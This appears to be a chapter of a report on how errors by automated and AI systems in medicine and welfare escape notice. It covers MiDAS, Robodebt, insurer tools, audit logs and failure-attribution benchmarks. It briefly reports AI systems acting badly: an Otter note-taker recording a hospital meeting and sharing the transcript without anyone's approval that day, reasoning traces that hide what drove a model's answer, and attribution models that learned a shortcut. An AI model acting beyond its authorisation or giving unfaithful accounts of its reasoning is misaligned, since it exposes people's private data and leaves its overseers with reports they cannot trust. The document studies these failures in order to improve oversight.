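The most common fault is also the hardest to see in a finished text. Suppose a woman who takes a blood thinner goes into hospital with pneumonia. On the third day she bleeds from the stomach, and the doctors stop the drug. Consider three faulty summaries of her stay:

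- **A hallucination.** The summary mentions a hip replacement she never had. She or her family doctor will probably notice.
- **An inaccuracy.** It gives a rash as the reason for stopping the blood thinner. The sentence looks plausible, but a reader who doubts it knows which entry in the record to look up.
- **An omission.** It describes the pneumonia, the antibiotics and her recovery, and never mentions the bleeding or the blood thinner. Every sentence is true.

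The record supports every sentence in the third summary, so checking each sentence against the record will not reveal the omission, whether a person or a program does the checking. To find the omission, someone has to read the notes from the whole stay and decide whether each entry belonged in the summary.

The reviewer also has to decide what counts as an omission, because a summary must leave out most of a hospital stay and whether a detail matters can depend on what happens next. A mildly abnormal kidney test may seem unimportant at discharge but matter a month later, when another doctor prescribes a drug that the kidneys clear. The 25% figure for omissions therefore depends partly on the raters' judgement, more so than the 2% figure for invented content.

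The physicians in Biro's study caught omissions about as often as false statements, but they could compare each draft with the patient's message. A family doctor who receives a discharge summary often has nothing to compare it with.

The physician who treated the woman is best placed to notice, since he may remember the bleed. But the 57% shows only that physicians found the drafts worth using, not whether they compared them with the notes or just looked at them quickly. A rejected draft doesn't imply an error either, because the physician might have already finished his own summary.

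An omission from the summary can also affect later decisions. If the family doctor's record doesn't mention the bleeding, the blood thinner stays on the list of current drugs. Months later the woman might ask an AI system to renew it. The bottle, the dispensing data and the family doctor's record would all support the request, and none of them would mention the bleeding, which is the reason to refuse.

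### What nobody learns from the cases that pass

Observing a system in use can answer questions that an experiment cannot. Utah's figures show how often real patients make requests that the AI will not handle, and how often physicians want more information before they sign. The Stanford pilot shows that physicians will use AI summaries in ordinary work. Observation can also reveal changes, such as a sudden fall in escalations after an update.

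The study is much less able to show how many errors get through. For every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended and the first physician approved 655 renewals. If 33 of those renewals (5%) went to patients whose own doctors had stopped the drug, and neither the AI nor the reviewer found out, the published figures of 72%, 91%, 28% and 69% would be the same as if all 655 were safe.

Complaints might eventually distinguish the two possibilities, but a low number fits either. Some of the 33 patients would ask their doctor or pharmacist why they had received the drug, while others would take it without asking. If one of them felt faint or developed a kidney problem, a doctor might attribute it to age or to the original disease.

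If physicians reviewed all of phase three's renewals in the same way, instead of 5–10%, they would find more of the errors that are visible in the AI's account of the patient. They would still approve the 33, for the same reason as before.

To detect those errors, an independent reviewer has to examine cases that both the AI and the company's physician approved, using information that neither of them had. The reviewer could make a decision from the full health record before seeing the AI's recommendation. The evaluators could also contact a random group of patients a few weeks later, ask what happened, and check with their usual doctors. For the Stanford summaries, a reviewer could similarly reread the whole record of some stays in which the physician accepted the draft.

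Utah's weaker rule on health records could make part of this possible. If some patients let Doctronic retrieve their records, an evaluator could compare the decision the AI would have made without the record with the one the record supports. The result would probably not apply to everyone, because patients without a regular doctor, who may need the service most, would have no record to retrieve and would be missing from the comparison.

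## Investigations of failures in benefits offices, insurers and medical records

In 2016 and 2017, the state of Michigan reviewed tens of thousands of fraud findings from its unemployment system and decided them again. The system, MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System), searched benefit claims for fraud. From October 2013 to August 2015, it could issue an accusation, set the penalty and begin collecting the money without staff involvement. In other cases, an investigator also examined the accusation. The review therefore covered both a fully autonomous workflow and a supervised one in the same agency over the same period.

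### What Michigan found when it looked again

The final figures come from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The reversal counts below are calculated from its percentages.

| Who made the original finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | About 34,200 |
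| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | About 9,900 |
| All | 62,784 | 70% | About 44,100 |

A reversal did not always mean that the person owed nothing. According to the agency, most of these cases involved people who had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. Michigan Public's *State refund for unemployment insurance debacle "a drop in the bucket"* called the 44,000 accusations "completely false", which is true of the fraud allegations but not necessarily of the alleged overpayments. A finding of fraud could add a penalty of four times the overpayment.

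A higher and better-known figure, 93%, comes from a review that the state finished in late 2016. FOX 17 (2016) reports that the state reviewed 22,427 cases, and Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* reports that 20,965 turned out not to be fraud. Michigan Public's *State review* explained at the time that the state had looked at only some of the system's cases, but later accounts often leave this out. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, for example, presents 93% as the system's error rate. If the 22,427 cases all belong to the 40,195 that the computer decided alone, the state reversed about 74% of the other 17,768, a lower share than in the early batch.

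### From a wage report to a seized tax refund

Five claimants sued the companies and officials behind MiDAS. A December 2020 opinion in their case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, describes how an accusation moved through the system:

1. MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported with the benefits that people claimed, and flagged any discrepancy.
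2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire.
3. If she did not answer within 10 days online or 14 days by post, it recorded that she had knowingly misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if she also indicated that she had not meant to give false information.
4. It sent her notices of the finding and a bill for the overpayment and the penalty.
5. If she did not appeal within 30 days, it demanded payment and then intercepted her tax refunds. If these did not cover the debt, the agency took money from her wages.

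The program treated silence or a ticked box as evidence that someone had intended to deceive the agency. It could not determine actual intent, which separates fraud from a mistake.

Errors entered this chain at several points, including the treatment of wages. Entitlement depends on what a person earns each week, but employers reported wages by the quarter. Where no weekly figures were available, the agency divided the quarterly total evenly across the weeks. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter, loses her job and claims benefits for the other seven. Averaging gives her $500 in each of the 13 weeks, including the seven in which she truthfully reported no wages. This creates a discrepancy in MiDAS, and the $500 figure does not look unusual.

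One of the five claimants, Khadija Cole, received a notice listing wages of $733.45 and an overpayment of $362 for each of 13 weeks. The system added a penalty of $18,824 to the total overpayment of $4,706. The identical weekly amounts suggest an average rather than a payroll record. Cole later admitted fraud in an agreement with the agency while she was bankrupt, so her case illustrates the method but is weaker evidence that she was innocent.

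Mismatches could also arise when claimants averaged their own income. Northern Express describes a woman whose part-time employer paid her every two weeks. She reported half of each payment as her weekly income, while the employer reported what she had actually earned each week. The figures did not match, and it took her a year and a half to clear herself.

Missing documents caused other false findings. A Detroit Free Press investigation, republished by Government Technology as *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, found signs that the agency had lost or corrupted data when it moved records from its 30-year-old mainframe. One landscaping worker had correctly reported that he quit his job, which should have stopped his benefits, but MiDAS accused him of fraud as if he had reported nothing. Another man faxed his answers to the agency, but they went into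 a separate store of scanned documents that MiDAS could not read. The agency would neither confirm nor deny a problem with the transfer, so the number of affected cases is unknown.

The notices also often failed to reach the people accused. MiDAS searched old claims, so many of these people no longer received benefits and had no reason to check their accounts with the agency. In the Michigan Supreme Court case *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), Teddy Broe said he had missed the messages about his case for this reason. Michelle Davison, one of the five claimants in the federal suit, had moved. The post office returned her notice in November 2014, and she gave the agency her new address in December, but it never resent the questionnaire. The next month it issued another finding of fraud. By her account, she learned of the accusation only when the tax authorities intercepted her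 refund.

The state unemployment agency treated a failure to reply as evidence of intent, so it could treat a discrepancy as fraud just because a person's address was out of date. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that a state audit in April 2016 also found that the agency needed to explain better to people why it had accused them.

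Claimants bore some responsibility for keeping their addresses current, and one of the five admitted deleting the agency's emails. In June 2023 an appeals court ruled for two agency supervisors in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The court noted that the agency had sent each of the four remaining claimants a questionnaire and notices months or years before taking any money. It found that the supervisors had broken no clearly established law, but it did not decide whether the notices met constitutional standards.

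### What the investigators changed

In Michigan, 44% of findings were wrong when staff were involved, compared with 85% when they were not. Staff involvement may not explain the difference, because this was not an experiment and the two groups of cases differed in other ways.

The agency did not assign cases to investigators at random. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes the supervised cases as ones that later involved both staff and contact with the claimant. Claimants who spoke to an investigator could explain discrepancies, while the cases handled by the computer alone probably included more people who never saw the questionnaire. Part of the gap between the two groups may therefore reflect whom the agency reached rather than how well its investigators judged the cases.

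The review also covered only people whom the agency had penalised, so the table omits accusations that investigators examined and dropped. The 44% is the share of wrong findings among those that staff let through. Calculating a catch rate would also require knowing how many accusations staff stopped.

Another 4,955 cases are missing because appeals had settled them, but including them would still leave a large gap between the two groups' reversal rates. If all of these cases had belonged to the supervised group and been wrong, that group's rate would rise from 44% to 54%. If all had belonged to the computer's group and been right, that group's rate would fall from 85% to 76%.

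"Staff involvement" could also mean very little. A staff member opened the files of Kristen Mendyk, a third claimant in the federal suit, but MiDAS decided them. Their status changed from "pending" to "closed" within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. A witness for the agency nevertheless testified that an examiner had made the findings. In May 2017 the agency counted roughly 28,000 cases with some staff involvement, but its final table lists 22,589 that went to an investigator, so its definition seems to have changed.

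The reversal rate of the supervised cases is informative even without a comparison. Why were so many findings wrong after a person had been involved? The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the reasons for the first 6,872 reversals in this group:

| Reason for the reversal | Share |
|---|---|
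| The agency had averaged the wages over a quarter | 72% |
| The claimant supplied new information | 15% |
| Information arrived after the decision and was already on file | 7.5% |
| There had been no overpayment | 5% |
| A judge had sent the case back | 0.5% |

The main error was in a rule that both staff and MiDAS applied. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted that staff who decided cases themselves followed the same logic trees, or branching rules, that were programmed into MiDAS. An investigator who applied these rules correctly to averaged wages would have reached the same wrong answer as MiDAS. Adding investigators would not have helped unless one of them had asked the employer for weekly wage figures.

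Some of the 72% may have been guilty. The US Department of Labor had disallowed averaging, so the agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages, and many employers were slow to do so. A person who had hidden wages would also have been cleared if the employer did not reply.

A consulting firm's advice may have made staff less inclined to disagree with MiDAS. CSG, which helped the state plan the system, recommended that an examiner review the computer's proposed decisions, but the examiner would need a manager's approval to depart from a decision and not to accept it. CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the penalties were too harsh, though that reluctance might have helped them catch some of the errors.

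### Twenty-two months before the switch-off

Claimants were the first to discover that the findings were wrong, and some of their cases reached a judge. On 29 April 2014, about seven months after MiDAS went live, an administrative judge dismissed the accusation against the landscaping worker and attributed it to a "glitch" in the new system. Other judges made similar findings that summer. The agency kept issuing automatic findings of fraud for another 15 months.

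In a later ruling in the same lawsuit, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan quoted Stephen Geskey, who ran the agency's policy unit, as saying that he had recommended against the logic trees for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". The agency's director testified that she had been unaware of any issues with the system. She had the automatic findings turned off in August 2015, after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often.

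Anyone at the agency could have seen some of the evidence in its totals. According to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), the backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015. The fund that received penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's report on the 93% review. Either total would have justified checking a few hundred cases by hand, although neither proves an error, since a better detector would also find more fraud.

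MiDAS kept a log that marked each change in a case with a staff member's name or, if the change was automatic, the word "batch". Years later, lawyers used the log to work out which steps nobody had looked at. The log didn't alert anyone to a problem at the time, because the program was doing what the agency had told it to do.

Correcting the errors took longer than the failure itself. FOX 17's *Thousands of unemployment cases reviewed; 8% affirmed as fraud* (2015) shows that by September 2015 staff had rechecked 7,328 disputed cases and confirmed fraud in only 582. Yet in May 2016 the governor's office still said that state law prevented it from reviewing cases more than a year old, as Michigan Public (2016) reported. In January 2017, according to the Associated Press (2017), a federal judge ordered the state to stop collecting on these findings until staff had reviewed and confirmed each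 one. The state finished its review that August. In January 2024, a court approved a $20 million settlement shared by about 3,000 people.

### Robodebt and the same average

Australia made the averaging error on a larger scale. Under the Robodebt scheme, piloted in 2015 and expanded in 2016, the welfare agency compared the income people had reported every two weeks with their annual income in tax records. If someone did not explain a difference, the agency divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as their income for each two-week period.

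Suppose a man earns A$26,000 from July to December and is then unemployed for six months. The calculation assigns him an income of A$1,000 for every fortnight of the year, including those in which he received benefits and correctly reported no income. Averages can distort more over longer periods, and Australia averaged over up to a year, compared with a quarter in Michigan. As in Michigan, a person who did not reply could automatically be given a debt. People who did reply often had to find payslips from years before.

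The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". It traced the warnings back to before the launch, when government lawyers advised in late 2014 that the scheme's method of averaging income did not fit the law. Recipients complained publicly in large numbers from around the end of 2016. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, held that an average did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal against such decisions or apply them to other cases.

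The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, nearly three years after the public complaints began and nearly five years after the legal advice. When a federal court approved a settlement in 2021, it said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

Carney's ruling shows why individual appeals were a poor remedy. A tribunal decides only the case before it, so a successful appeal cancelled one debt while the rule that had produced it continued to produce others. Someone else had to find out how many other cases had the same fault. Rulings by Michigan judges in 2014 had the same limited effect.

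### What carries over from fixed rules to learned models

Both systems followed rules that people had written, and neither learned from data. The Michigan court described MiDAS as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". Two companies that had worked on MiDAS argued in their defence that it involved no artificial intelligence and that automatic decision-making was a "myth". The court replied that the claimants had complained about a rigid process that reached a finding whether or not anyone had heard their side, and never about artificial intelligence.

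That process could just as easily be built around a language model. The model might read an employer's letter and misjudge the date a job ended. If the next step treats a missing reply as an admission, and the step after that takes the person's tax refund, that person is in the same position as Davison. A supervisor who works from the model's summary is in much the same position as Michigan's investigators, who worked from the agency's averages.

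Errors made by a learned model are harder to diagnose than those made by a fixed rule. A fixed rule treats identical inputs identically, and anyone with the code can read it. Michigan could therefore attribute 72% of a group of reversals to one practice and look for the same practice in other files. A learned model might misread a date in one letter and read it correctly in another with slightly different wording. Investigators could not trace the error to a line of code, and finding one error would help them less in finding the rest.

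A learned model would also have an advantage over MiDAS because it could use what people wrote in their own words. If a claimant had ticked the wrong box, MiDAS ignored her statement that she had made an honest mistake. A learned model could take the statement into account or send the case to a person, though it might also misinterpret it.

### The disputes over insurers' denials

The evidence about American health insurers is weaker because courts have mostly ruled on which claims may go forward, not on what the software did.

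Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023 over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long an older patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. They allege that the company used the estimates to override doctors and cut off payment too early. UnitedHealth denies this and says the tool helps to plan care and does not decide coverage. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The judge did not find that anyone had wrongly lost care because of the tool.

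The families also allege that more than 90% of the denials that patients appeal are reversed, and the press has often repeated this as the tool's error rate. The figure has the same weakness as Michigan's 93%, but to a greater degree, because the complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. On those figures, patients would contest 20 of every 10,000 denials and win about 18, and nobody would learn whether the other 9,980 were right. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make the overall error rate lower than 90%, but some patients with strong cases may have been too ill to appeal.

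In October 2024, a Senate subcommittee's investigators used UnitedHealthcare's own data to report that the insurer's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9% of requests in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. These figures are firmer evidence than the complaint, but they do not separate the effect of nH Predict from that of other changes in how the company handled requests.

Cigna's simpler system, PxDx, compares the code for a test or procedure with a list of diagnoses for which the insurer considers it justified. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, using internal records, that Cigna's doctors had used it to reject more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022. The doctors had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours in total. The clerk in the earlier example averaged 15 seconds per letter.

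Cigna disputes the reporting and says that the system speeds up payment for common, low-cost tests, that it involves no artificial intelligence, and that because the check happens after treatment, no one is refused care. Policyholders sued in California in 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of their case to continue. It is for that court to decide whether the reviews broke the terms of their insurance. If the reported times are right, the doctors cannot have read the patients' records, and their approval added little more than their names.

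Outsiders brought both disputes to light. Families challenged the end of payments for nursing care, and reporters at the health news site STAT investigated the tool behind those decisions. In Cigna's case, a patient who was a doctor contested the refusal to pay for a blood test, and former employees described the process to reporters. The company already had records of the time spent per claim, but they served as a warning only after someone outside the company saw them.

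### A false diagnosis and an uninvited note-taker

In the London case described at the start, a nurse found the false diabetes diagnosis by chance, after the invitation to eye screening had gone out. In Nolan's account, no log or automatic check flagged the error.

The NHS representative who replied to Nolan attributed the incident to a single human error. That may account for the reviewer's part, which was to notice the mistake but save the wrong version. It does not explain why the tool produced a summary of someone who did not exist, or establish whether it had done so for other patients. The practice could look for some such cases by searching its records for "Health City", the invented address in the summary, but that search would miss a false diagnosis with a real address.

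In September 2024, doctors at an Ontario hospital held an online meeting about their patients. An AI note-taker, Otter, joined the call, recorded it, and emailed a summary and a link to the transcript to the people on the invitation. No one reported a factual error by the tool. According to Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner, who examined the incident, the tool belonged to a doctor who had left the hospital more than a year earlier. His personal email address was still on the recurring invitation, and he had connected the tool to his calendar, so it attended the meeting without him.

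Neither the doctor nor anyone at the hospital had to do anything on the day. Each step followed from a permission someone had given earlier. The hospital had invited the address, the meeting was in the calendar, and the tool was set to join and to share its notes. In Reason's terms, the old invitation was a latent failure that did no harm until the doctor installed the software.

The hospital learned of the recording because, soon after the meeting, the tool sent it to the people it had recorded. If the transcript had gone only to the tool's owner, the doctors might never have known. The participant list may well have shown the note-taker during the call, but such a list helps only if somebody reads it and knows who should be there.

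### How the failures came to light

| Case | Who noticed | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | Claimants, judges and some staff | 15 months from an early court finding to the switch-off |
| Robodebt | Government lawyers, then recipients | Nearly five years from the legal advice to the end of averaging alone |
| nH Predict (disputed) | Patients' families and reporters | No agreed error from which to count |
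| PxDx (disputed) | A patient, former employees and reporters | No agreed error from which to count |
| False diabetes diagnosis | The reviewer, then a nurse | Until after the screening invitation |
| Ontario note-taker | People who received the email | Soon after the meeting, but more than a year after the doctor left |

The accounts of these cases include no example of someone first discovering the problem from a log. The people who noticed usually had information that the system lacked, such as when they had worked or whether they had diabetes. Many had also lost money or received a puzzling letter, which gave them a reason to check.

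People have less reason to question an error in their favour. The Detroit Free Press found a man who had failed to register for work, which was required before he could receive benefits. MiDAS did not detect the omission and paid him for months. Nothing suggests that he complained. The mistake came to light after the agency accused him of fraud for taking the money, and a judge called the agency's evidence laughable. The known failures of benefits systems are mostly wrongful debts and refusals, but wrongful payments may be undercounted because recipients are less likely to question them.

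Michigan's review is unusual because the state rechecked cases whether or not anyone had complained, but it covered only accusations of fraud. The newspaper also found people whom the agency had wrongly denied benefits without accusing them of anything, and the review left these cases out. The review also would not have found fraud that MiDAS missed.

Cases like these show how a failure can happen, but not how common it is. Nobody knows how many benefits offices have run similar systems without harm, or how many have done harm that no one has traced. The known cases are also likely to be larger than the unknown ones. Suppose each person affected by an error has a 1% chance of noticing it and making it public, independently of the others. An error that affects 10 people then has about a 10% chance of coming to light, one that affects 100 has a 63% chance, and one that affects 10,000 is almost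 certain to be found.

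## What audit logs can and cannot reveal

In the failures described so far, people consulted the logs only after noticing a problem, if at all. What they could learn depended on what the software had recorded.

Suppose the patient in the letter example rings the practice in June to ask why he was invited to diabetic eye screening. The practice manager wants to know how diabetes got into his medical notes, and she needs a different record to answer each of her questions.

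| Question | Record | Entry for the false diabetes code |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | Access log | The letter-processing account opened the patient's record at 10:14 on 12 May |
| What changed? | Action log | The account added the code for type 2 diabetes, then booked an eye screening |
| From which source? | Provenance record | The code came from the second line of step 2's output, which came from the cardiology letter |
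| Under which model and instructions? | Model and prompt record | Version 4.2 of the model, with the instructions revised on 3 May |
| What reason did the system give? | Reasoning trace | "The letter documents type 2 diabetes" |
| Who approved it? | Approval record | The clerk signed off the batch at 17:40 |

### The layers of a log

The term "audit log" usually refers to access logs and action logs. An access log shows which account opened which record and when, and hospitals use it largely to catch staff who look at records without a good reason. An action log shows each change and, for an agent, should also include every tool call with its inputs and result. The manager can learn from these two logs when the code appeared and what the system booked because of it, but not where the code came from.

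Tracing health data to its sources requires a provenance record. FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging health data, has separate formats for audit logs and provenance records. An AuditEvent records the type and time of an event, the people or devices involved, and the data they used. A Provenance entry describes a particular piece of data, such as a diagnosis, and records its sources, who or what produced it, and on whose behalf. For example, if an account added a code to a patient's record at 10:14 based on a cardiology letter, the AuditEvent would show when the account added the code, and the Provenance entry would link the code to the letter.

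FHIR provides the fields, but the software has to fill them in. Many applications could reasonably name only the letter. The manager would then have to read the whole letter to find the sentence about the mother, which is tolerable for one patient but not for 500.

The model and prompt record matters because the same letter can produce a different result after an update. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) illustrates this with an invented assistant that drafts notes for primary care clinicians. Several months after launch, a safety team notices that some patients' abnormal test results were followed up late, and that the assistant had drafted many of the notes. To find out whether the assistant contributed to the delays, the team needs to know which version drafted each note, which instructions and settings were active,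 and who approved the expansion beyond the first users. In many organisations, these details are scattered across vendor documents, configuration files and emails.

If the instructions changed on 3 May, the manager at the practice could identify a group of letters to recheck. She could also run the cardiology letter through the old and new instructions, if the vendor still offers the same version of the model.

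She would also want to know what each step received, which is easy to establish in the language Guan and colleagues propose. But a step in that language can use only its declared inputs, so if step 3 receives only the extracted diagnoses, it cannot detect the reference to the mother.

The reasoning trace is the least reliable layer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises earlier findings that models often use a hint in the prompt without mentioning it in the trace. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that traces from nine open-weight models often did not show when the model had settled on its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found misleading traces on ordinary prompts too, though rarely, and concludes that traces are better for flagging unreliable answers than for certifying correct ones. The manager can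 therefore treat "the letter documents type 2 diabetes" as a lead to check against the letter, but not as an explanation of how the model reached its answer.

### What a complete log leaves open

Even if the practice has all of these records and nobody has altered them, the manager can't tell from them whether the patient has diabetes. Every entry in the table is accurate, since the system added the code at 10:14 and took it from the letter. Some logs also store a digital fingerprint of each entry in the next one, so that later changes can be detected, but this doesn't show whether the recorded diagnosis was correct.

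Omissions are harder to find. Suppose step 2 also left out the new blood pressure drug. The action log records only the codes that the system added, so it has no entry for the drug. A missing entry is informative only if something else shows that it should exist. Here, only the letter shows that, and the manager has no reason to open the letter unless she already suspects a problem.

The approval record shows that the clerk signed off 120 entries at 17:40, but not whether she read them. Timings can rule out careful reading in extreme cases, such as the reported average of 1.2 seconds per claim at Cigna, but they can't prove that someone read carefully. If a letter was open on the clerk's screen for four minutes, she may have been reading it or talking on the phone.

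An access log records which account was used, but someone or something other than the account's owner may have used it. Suppose a medical practice connects an AI agent through a partner's login because that is quicker than creating a separate account. The log then shows the partner opening 120 records in half an hour while she was seeing patients. Anyone who looks at the whole half-hour will guess that software opened them. But if a single code was added at 10:14, nobody can tell whether she typed it herself, told the agent to add it, or knew nothing about it.

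A FHIR audit entry can name a device as the actor and also name the person it acted for, but only if the agent has its own identity in the system. A decade ago, the MiDAS log already distinguished automatic changes by marking them with the word "batch".

Agents without their own identity may be common in hospitals. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a survey of 250 officials responsible for security and AI strategy in health care, 72% of whom said that AI tools or agents were going into use without formal approval from the IT department. The survey was conducted for Imprivata, a digital security company with an interest in the result, and did not ask how the tools log in. But a tool that the IT department doesn't know about is unlikely to have its own account and may well run under the login of whoever installed it.

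A separate account for the agent would show who acted, but not who is responsible. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) makes this distinction about audit records in general. They can help to attribute a technical failure, but allocating legal or organisational responsibility is a different task. In the example, the log can show that the agent added the code, but who is at fault depends on what the vendor, the partner who bought the system and the clerk who signed the batch had each agreed to do.

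A log also does not alert anyone to an error by itself. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) contrasts traditional programs, which report an exception at the point where they fail, with agents, which can continue to a wrong result without reporting one. The practice's action log would contain the diabetes codes entered after the faulty model update, but someone would have to think of counting them to notice the jump.

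Finally, a log can outlast the material it refers to. Suppose an AI scribe drafts a note from a recorded consultation and replaces the prescribed drug with one of a similar name. The vendor deletes recordings after 30 days because storing them is a serious privacy risk, and a pharmacist queries the drug on day 45. The log still shows which recording the note came from, the recording's length and which model processed it, but the practice has only the doctor's and the patient's memories to compare with the note.

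### Tests of finding the faulty step

Researchers test whether an AI model can find the faulty step when a manager already knows that something went wrong. They give the model the log of a failed run and ask which step caused the failure.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for this task, Who&When. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents work together on questions that require web searches, files and calculations. The paper defines a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If a run has several, the earliest counts. For the false diabetes code, that would be the error at step 2.

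Identifying the agent and step responsible for a failure is difficult for people as well as AI. Three experts spent a combined 84 hours annotating failures, about 27 minutes each, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers. The best of the first three AI methods named the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%.

Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *RecordRoute* that their method finds the right step in 90.86% of cases. This is about six times the earlier figure, from little more than a year before, but the two come from different test data. RecordRoute was tested on a later benchmark, Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's developers took successful runs, planted one error in each, and kept the runs that then failed. The original Who&When used failures that agents produced on their own.

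Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, tested the same methods on both benchmarks, which shows how much the data matter:

| Method | Failures tested | Origin of the errors | Faulty step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best first method, 2025 | 184 from Who&When | Agents' own | 14.2% |
| One model reads the whole log, 2026 | 184 from Who&When | Agents' own | 15–18% |
| One model reads the whole log, 2026 | 300 from Who&When Pro | Planted | 68–72% |
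| DeFA | 184 from Who&When | Agents' own | 49–53% |
| DeFA | 300 from Who&When Pro | Planted | 76–80% |
| RecordRoute | 6,257 from Who&When Pro | Planted | 90.9% |
| RecordRoute | 126 from Who&When | Agents' own | 37.5% |
| RecordRoute | 218 from TraceElephant | Agents' own | 27.1% |

With the same models and the same simple method, accuracy was about four times as high on planted errors, partly because the runs were shorter. Runs in Who&When Pro average about six records, compared with 27 in TraceElephant, another benchmark. Picking a record at random gives 31% accuracy on Who&When Pro and 9% on TraceElephant.

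Planted errors can also differ from the surrounding steps in ways unrelated to the mistake. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-based classifier on the two systems in Who&When Pro that record the agent's reasoning. It scored each step without seeing the others, and found the planted error in 100% of runs from one system and 95% from the other. In the first system, the planting procedure had also left the steps after the error without any reasoning. A rule that ignores the wording and always picks the last step with reasoning was right 99.7% of the time.

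Models trained on such data may learn to detect missing reasoning instead of errors. Xu and Gao trained four models on labels from the system with the missing reasoning, and all four scored at least 99.7%. When the researchers filled the gaps after the error with plausible reasoning, the models' scores fell by 31 to 99 points. The scores of models without this training fell by at most 9 points, but those models had found only 56% to 59% of the errors before the gaps were filled.

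Xu and Gao did not test RecordRoute, but it has a similar design. It was trained on the benchmark's labels, and it scores each record in a new run by the record's own words and their overlap with the task, without comparing one step with another. It still found 86.75% of the planted errors when the researchers hid the content words, which suggests that much of its success does not depend on what the steps are about. On agent systems absent from its training data, it did no better overall than always choosing the last step (49.0% against 49.4%).

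This weakness would matter at the practice, where only a comparison with the letter shows that step 2's output is wrong.

DeFA's result on the original 184 failures is the fairest measure of progress. DeFA identifies which steps used information from which earlier steps, then traces suspicious steps backward and forward along these links. In one case, a web-browsing agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, and another agent compared it with a second ranking at step 16. At step 19, the system answered that five films appeared in both. The correct answer was six; the second agent had left out *Demon Slayer*, which was in the table. DeFA correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error.

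DeFA has to infer these links because the logs don't contain them. A good provenance record would supply them directly.

Even imperfect methods can save an investigator time. RecordRoute's top three suggestions included the correct step for 78% of the 126 failures from Who&When. The manager could check those three steps quickly, keeping in mind that the right one may not be among them.

### How much the log has to contain

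Some of the low scores are due more to the logs than to the methods. The Who&When logs record each agent's output but not its input. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that developers could not reliably identify the faulty step from outputs alone in at least 21% of Who&When cases.

The TraceElephant benchmark contains 220 failures with complete logs, including every step's inputs and the system's configuration. An AI agent that could search these logs found the faulty step in 30% of cases. Without the inputs and configuration, the figure fell to 17%. Letting the agent rerun parts of the workflow to test possible causes raised it from 30% to only 33%, so even with complete logs the agent missed the faulty step in most cases.

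The benchmark also differs from Who&When in which step it counts as faulty. If a later step was explicitly meant to catch a mistake and missed it, Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to that step. In the letter example, the Who&When rule places the fault at step 2, while this rule could place it at the clerk's evening sign-off, at least for the eye screening, which she could still have cancelled. Both rules are defensible for repairing software. But an organisation that uses such a tool to investigate incidents should know which rule the tool applies, because under Chen and colleagues' rule the fault tends to fall on the reviewer.

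Zhu and Pu (2026) varied the contents of the log while keeping the failure the same in *TelemetrySuffBench*. In their simulated workflows, an agent has to update one record, such as a customer's order, but picks up a reference to a different valid record. Every later step works normally, the workflow updates the wrong record, and a final check detects the mismatch. The diabetes error is similar, except that the letter workflow has no final check against the right answer.

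Researchers gave five leading models logs of 216 faulty and 96 correct runs. When the logs listed the events, their status and how they were connected, but left out most of the content, the models were almost perfect at recognising that a run had failed. However, they located the origin of the failure in at most 0.5% of cases. With full logs, they located it in 34% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. When the researchers removed only the record of which reference the agent had chosen, this fell to zero for every model.

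That last result follows partly from the design. The runs came in pairs with different origins, and when the logs left out the choice of reference, the two in each pair were identical, so no reader could have told them apart. Real logs are messier and may contain other clues. But a practice could easily have a log that lists a time and a "completed" status for all six steps and doesn't record what step 2 extracted.

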